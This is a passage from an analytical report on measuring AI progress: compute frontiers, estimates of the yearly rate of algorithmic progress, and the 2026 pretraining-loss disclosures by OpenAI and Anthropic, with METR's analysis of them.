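The large number of models makes the boundary look more certain than it is. At least 633 of the leaderboard's models, about one in seven, build on Llama 3 8B. They share its pretraining data, strengths and weaknesses, so they are not 633 independent pieces of evidence about what a model can achieve with that compute budget. If the scores of 100 models from one base have a correlation of just 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about nine independent models. The agent calculated statistical significance as if every model were independent, and its page includes a warning that the results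 overstate the evidence.

A column of points can also be high because of one unusually good base model. Another developer with the same compute but a worse base model could not reach that height by fine-tuning. Counting base models would be a better way to judge how well the data support the boundary at each budget.

The compute figures are estimates too. A twofold error in the token count moves a whole column of models by 0.3 on the logarithmic axis, which spans 4.6 units. This matters little where the boundary is flat but could shift the boundary by several points where it is steep. The analysis also leaves out a fifth of the leaderboard's models because their token counts or sizes are missing, and developers who keep these figures private may differ from those who publish them.

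The boundary reflects methods that developers had already used, so a new type of training could put a model well above it. Zhang and colleagues expect such a change to appear first as a negative coverage error, a sign that the curve needs refitting. An increase in uploaded models contaminated with test questions would produce the same error, so someone would still have to determine the cause.

### Giving each family its own line

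Pooling all the models assumes that a FLOP is equally useful to every developer. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had avoided this assumption in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected 77 base models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, and fitted a separate relation between compute and ability for each family.

They first reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers that captured about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within each family, ability followed a straight line:

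ability = θ × log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ from family to family. All families share a second relation, an S-shaped curve from ability to the score on a harder task. A family that turns compute into ability inefficiently can therefore still help to predict that score from ability.

Ruan and colleagues also convert each model's ability into the compute that Llama 2 would have needed to match it, which gives compute multipliers relative to Llama 2.

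To test the method, they fitted it to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4×10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On arithmetic and language tasks that small models mostly fail, predictions from ability were much more accurate than predictions from FLOPs alone. They also published forecasts in May 2024, which held up well on models released over the next few months, including Llama 3.1 405B. When they predicted the effect of prompting methods, fitting to 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as fitting to all 47, and in this case the chosen models did beat a random selection.

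The lines for individual families have weak support because a typical family has only three to five sizes. A straight line through three rising points nearly always fits well, so the close fits that Ruan and colleagues report within families are weaker evidence than they seem. Placing a family's line also requires benchmark scores from that family, so a developer with a budget but no models yet can't use this method to forecast a score. The pooled boundary at least gives that developer the upper end of what others have achieved.

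Zhang and colleagues also found that three underlying abilities explained about 95 per cent of the variation in scores across their six benchmarks. When they pooled all the families, only the first ability rose clearly with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third generally rose too, but within single families. Pooling families can hide those trends because developers use different data and methods.

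## Frontier laboratories: yearly efficiency gains read from a few large models

As developers improve their methods, reaching the same performance takes less compute, so the compute frontier shifts left on a chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Researchers call the speed of this shift the rate of algorithmic progress. The term covers every source of improvement other than the amount of arithmetic, including network design, optimizers and training data.

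Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3× to 60×. The companies with the largest models train few of them and rarely disclose how much compute they used, so a single model or assumption can change an estimate severalfold.

### From a moving frontier to a yearly rate

Suppose that reaching some score took C₁ FLOPs at first and C₂ FLOPs t years later. The yearly rate is then

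(C₁/C₂)^(1/t)

If the compute needed to reach a given performance fell from 8×10²³ to 2×10²³ FLOPs in two years, the saving was fourfold, or 2× a year. The yearly figure is the compute multiplier of the new frontier over the old one, expressed as a constant yearly factor.

New large models usually score higher than old ones instead of matching them with less compute. An analyst therefore has to convert a gain in performance into a saving in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this relation:

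capability = k × ln C + b

The slope k is the benefit of extra compute within one training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Because the slope k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated efficiency gain. The central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give 5.9× a year. With the same Δb, a slope of 0.20 would give 4.4× and a slope of 0.12 would give 11.9×.

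### Three estimates of the rate

The usual reference point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 test results on two standard text datasets, WikiText and Penn Treebank, for models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data became more effective each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about three each year.

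*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures capability instead of loss. Benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. Ho and colleagues joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α × (capability − difficulty)))

The fit gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness α, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. To find k, the researchers looked at three families whose models share a recipe: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. They then calculated b for the other models and measured how fast it rose among those that set new capability records.

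The central estimate was 6× a year, but the full range was 1× to 50×. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and that from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain Llama 3.1's low slope and trusted it less, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

The third and highest estimate comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each capability level, it selects the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against date. The median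 slope across levels is 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60×.

The last column below shows what each rate implies for a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOPs at first.

| Estimate | Data | What it tracks | Compute saving per year | Compute needed two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Loss on two text collections, 2012–2023 | Pretraining only | about 3× | 1.1×10²⁴ |
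| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Recipe quality of the most capable models | about 6× (1× to 50×) | 2.8×10²³ |
| MIRI, median | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | Lowest compute yet for each capability level | 16× | 3.9×10²² |
| MIRI, weighted average | the same | the same | about 60× | 2.8×10²¹ |

The estimates differ partly because the first covers pretraining alone, while the other two count any gain from post-training as algorithmic progress. This difference matters most after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the joined scale, publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

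The second and third estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues track the leading models as they reach new levels of performance, while MIRI tracks later models that catch up to a level already reached. Catching up is probably easier, because the first developer to reach a level has little reason to use compute efficiently, and later developers know the level is possible. They can also train on a leading model's output, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because their compute totals omit the compute used for the teacher model.

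### How one wasteful model steepens the line

The main objection to the 60× figure is that it depends heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both used a lot of compute for the performance they reached. When such a model is the first to reach a performance level, the line for that level starts very high, and any ordinary model that reaches it later looks like a breakthrough in efficiency.

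Suppose the first model to reach a level of performance used 4×10²⁶ FLOPs, a second used 4×10²⁵ six months later, and a third used 10²⁵ after a year. A least-squares line fitted to the logarithm of compute falls 40× a year. If the first model had needed only 10²⁶ FLOPs, the line would fall 10× a year, even though the later models are the same. The slope here depends only on the first and last models, because the second comes exactly halfway between them in time.

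The steep slope is still a fair measure of how quickly others catch up, since some leaders did waste compute, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve. MIRI seems to allow for this in its forecast for the following year, which is 20× with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

Removing wasteful models can lower or raise the estimate, because a wasteful model makes progress look faster if it comes at the start of the period and slower if it comes at the end. Ho and colleagues repeated their calculation using only the models with the best recipe quality at each date, which excludes wasteful models. Their estimate rose from 6× to about 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×.

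Picking the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level creates another bias, similar to the one that led Zhang and colleagues to use a quantile instead of the best scores. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of most large models, and the model with the lowest estimate is often one whose compute they underestimated. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest estimate among ten equally efficient models will be about a third of that model's true compute.

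### Gains that grow with compute

All three rates express progress as a single multiplier that applies to every budget. In the relation used by Ho and colleagues, a better recipe raises b and leaves k unchanged, so the old and new lines are parallel. They note that progress could also change k, but say they lacked the data to test this.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published by Gundlach and colleagues in 2025, gave evidence against parallel lines. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual innovations from small models and adding published results for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the remainder came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Loss fell faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs,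 so the Transformers' advantage grew from modest in small runs to very large in big ones.

The multiplier for a scale-dependent gain changes with the amount of training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design has a multiplier of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 at 10²⁵. If the multiplier grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 2.4 at 10²³. A company could adopt the design at 10²³ FLOPs and reuse it unchanged in a run of 10²⁵. Its multiplier over dense models would rise from 2.4 to 4, and an outsider could mistake that increase for about half a year of research progress at 3× a year.

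The distortion depends on how far apart the measurements are. Davidson argues that it is small for AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months, when their budgets have grown only slightly. An estimate that spans 2012 to 2023 covers much more growth in compute.

Small experiments also give lower rates than the studies of large models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data improved efficiency 12.0× and better recipes 3.7×, measured by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year.

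This is well below even the 3× estimate for pretraining. Innovations that help only in large runs would explain a gap in that direction. But the experiment also leaves out everything companies kept secret, and easy benchmarks may not reflect all the improvements, so the difference does not isolate the effect of scale.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements from their own pretraining programmes for the first time. OpenAI's came on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in predicting text underlies most of the advances in AI. He proposes loss as a shared measure for deciding when developers should slow down. He reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss defined at the start.

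The measurements cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out code from OpenAI's own software. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76. This drop means that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

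METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

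Fits of this kind can show a break where none exists. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated capability scores that rose at a constant rate, and it produced a false result of at least a doubling in that rate 38 per cent of the time. A sevenfold change is much larger than a doubling, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Its exact size is less certain, and METR's own range is four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

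Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 from 2026. Apart from GPT-4.5, loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A line through record-low losses would therefore drop sharply in early 2025 and stay level until GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's newer models back to the loss GPT-4.5 had already reached.

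Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, and its longer tokens are harder to predict. If the average token became 5 per cent longer, a model with a loss of 0.90 would have a loss of 0.945 without predicting the text any worse. That 0.045 rise would hide two years of decline at the earlier rate, and the later decline would look faster by comparison.

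The test text may also favour recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, since OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train more on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text.

### More compute or better methods

Even a perfectly measured curve of loss against date would not give a rate of algorithmic progress, because it has no compute axis. In the Chinchilla form of the frontier, a recipe with compute multiplier m reaches the loss

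L = E + K × (mC)^(−γ)

The formula contains only the product mC, often called effective compute, so doubling the compute C lowers loss exactly as much as doubling the multiplier m. An observer who sees the loss but neither m nor C can at best work out how much their product grew.

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor E is 0.50 and the exponent γ is 0.15. A year of decline at the earlier rate, from a loss of 0.90 to 0.878, then takes 1.5 times the effective compute. A year at the later rate, from 0.90 to 0.744, takes 27 times. Very different histories could produce that growth:

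| Growth in compute | Growth in the multiplier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27× | 1× | A much larger run with the old recipe |
| 9× | 3× | A large run, with research at the usual pace |
| 3× | 9× | A moderately larger run that used two years of research at once |
| 1× | 27× | A breakthrough in methods at constant compute |

The model is at the same point on OpenAI's chart in all four rows. The total is also uncertain because it depends on the floor, E. With E at 0.30 and the same exponent, reaching the later rate would take only 7.4 times the effective compute.

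Because the plot omits training compute, it does not give GPT-5.5's compute multiplier over GPT-4.5. The multiplier is 10 if GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute of GPT-4.5, and 1 if it took the same amount. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the disclosure and asked for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, from which readers could work out the multiplier.

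The third row of the table matches an account by gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept improving their methods during that time, but no successful large model used the improvements. Around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, the company finished a model known as Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as the product of two years of research. OpenAI could then use chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession.

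On this account, the pace of research need not have changed. If progress of 3× a year is held back for two years, it appears as a single ninefold gain. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. The account relies on public remarks and outside estimates of how long large runs take. It fits the date of the break well, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to test it.

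According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki expects the next important group of capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, possibly as soon as 2027. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026 and more than three years at the earlier rate. If a backlog of research and chips caused the recent decline, the decline should slow once OpenAI uses it up. If better methods or AI-assisted research caused it, the decline could continue at the same rate or speed up.

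### Equal loss and unequal capability

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve, written up by Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers, so it doesn't measure what that stage adds.

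OpenAI's models show how much capability scores can differ at nearly the same loss. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. The brief describes the index as Anthropic's internal one, though Epoch AI's public index gives o1 almost the same score, 142.7. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds OpenAI's o3, which has roughly the same loss and a score of 149.

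o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, a gain that took models without reasoning more than two and a half years. On a frontier of loss against pretraining compute, the two models would have the same height, so the chart would not explain the gap. On a frontier of capability against pretraining compute, o1 would look like a large gain in pretraining efficiency, although reinforcement learning produced most of that gain.

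Open models allow a rough estimate of how common such gains are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, which had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used a linear fit to predict each reasoning model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The frontier of open models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the improvement came without a lower loss.

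Ivanov used only text written after the models' training data ended and corrected for their different tokenizers. The results were similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. That weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's choice of code, but only indirectly, because the 19 models included none of OpenAI's closed ones. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure of one half applies to closed models.

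If loss and capability measure partly different things, a sudden change in one need not appear in the other. METR found that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index began to rise faster in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, as a reasoning model does when it works through a problem. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes.

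Suppose an index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, better reasoning adds 12 points and better pretraining adds 2. In the second, reasoning adds 4 and pretraining adds 10. The index follows a straight line, but the loss curve bends sharply between the two years. OpenAI's models roughly fit this pattern, since its reasoning models arrived while loss was flat. METR offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

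### Two laboratories and an undisclosed axis

Anthropic's curve cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company measured loss on its own code, and code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict. A lower loss at one company could reflect tidier code. Magic's comparison with Nvidia's model had already shown how much the choice of text matters.

The shapes of the two curves are easier to compare than their heights. Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after Anthropic's reply and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not, but the two curves were measured on different text, so they are weak evidence for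 any particular cause.

Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. That is at most 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which performs far below them. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes the experiments that produce better algorithms.

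An upper limit on compute that most of a year's models share is too coarse for drawing a frontier. Models trained with 10²⁵ and 9×10²⁵ FLOPs both satisfy it, but their multipliers would differ by a factor of nine if they had the same loss.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This affects the yearly rates because outside researchers have to rely on such estimates. In the relation used by Ho and colleagues, overstating a model's compute threefold lowers its estimated recipe quality by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, which is about seven months of progress at their central rate. If outsiders overstated every model's compute by the same factor, the yearly rate would not change. If they overstated it only for recent models, perhaps by assuming that budgets had kept growing as before, the true rate would be higher than the published one.
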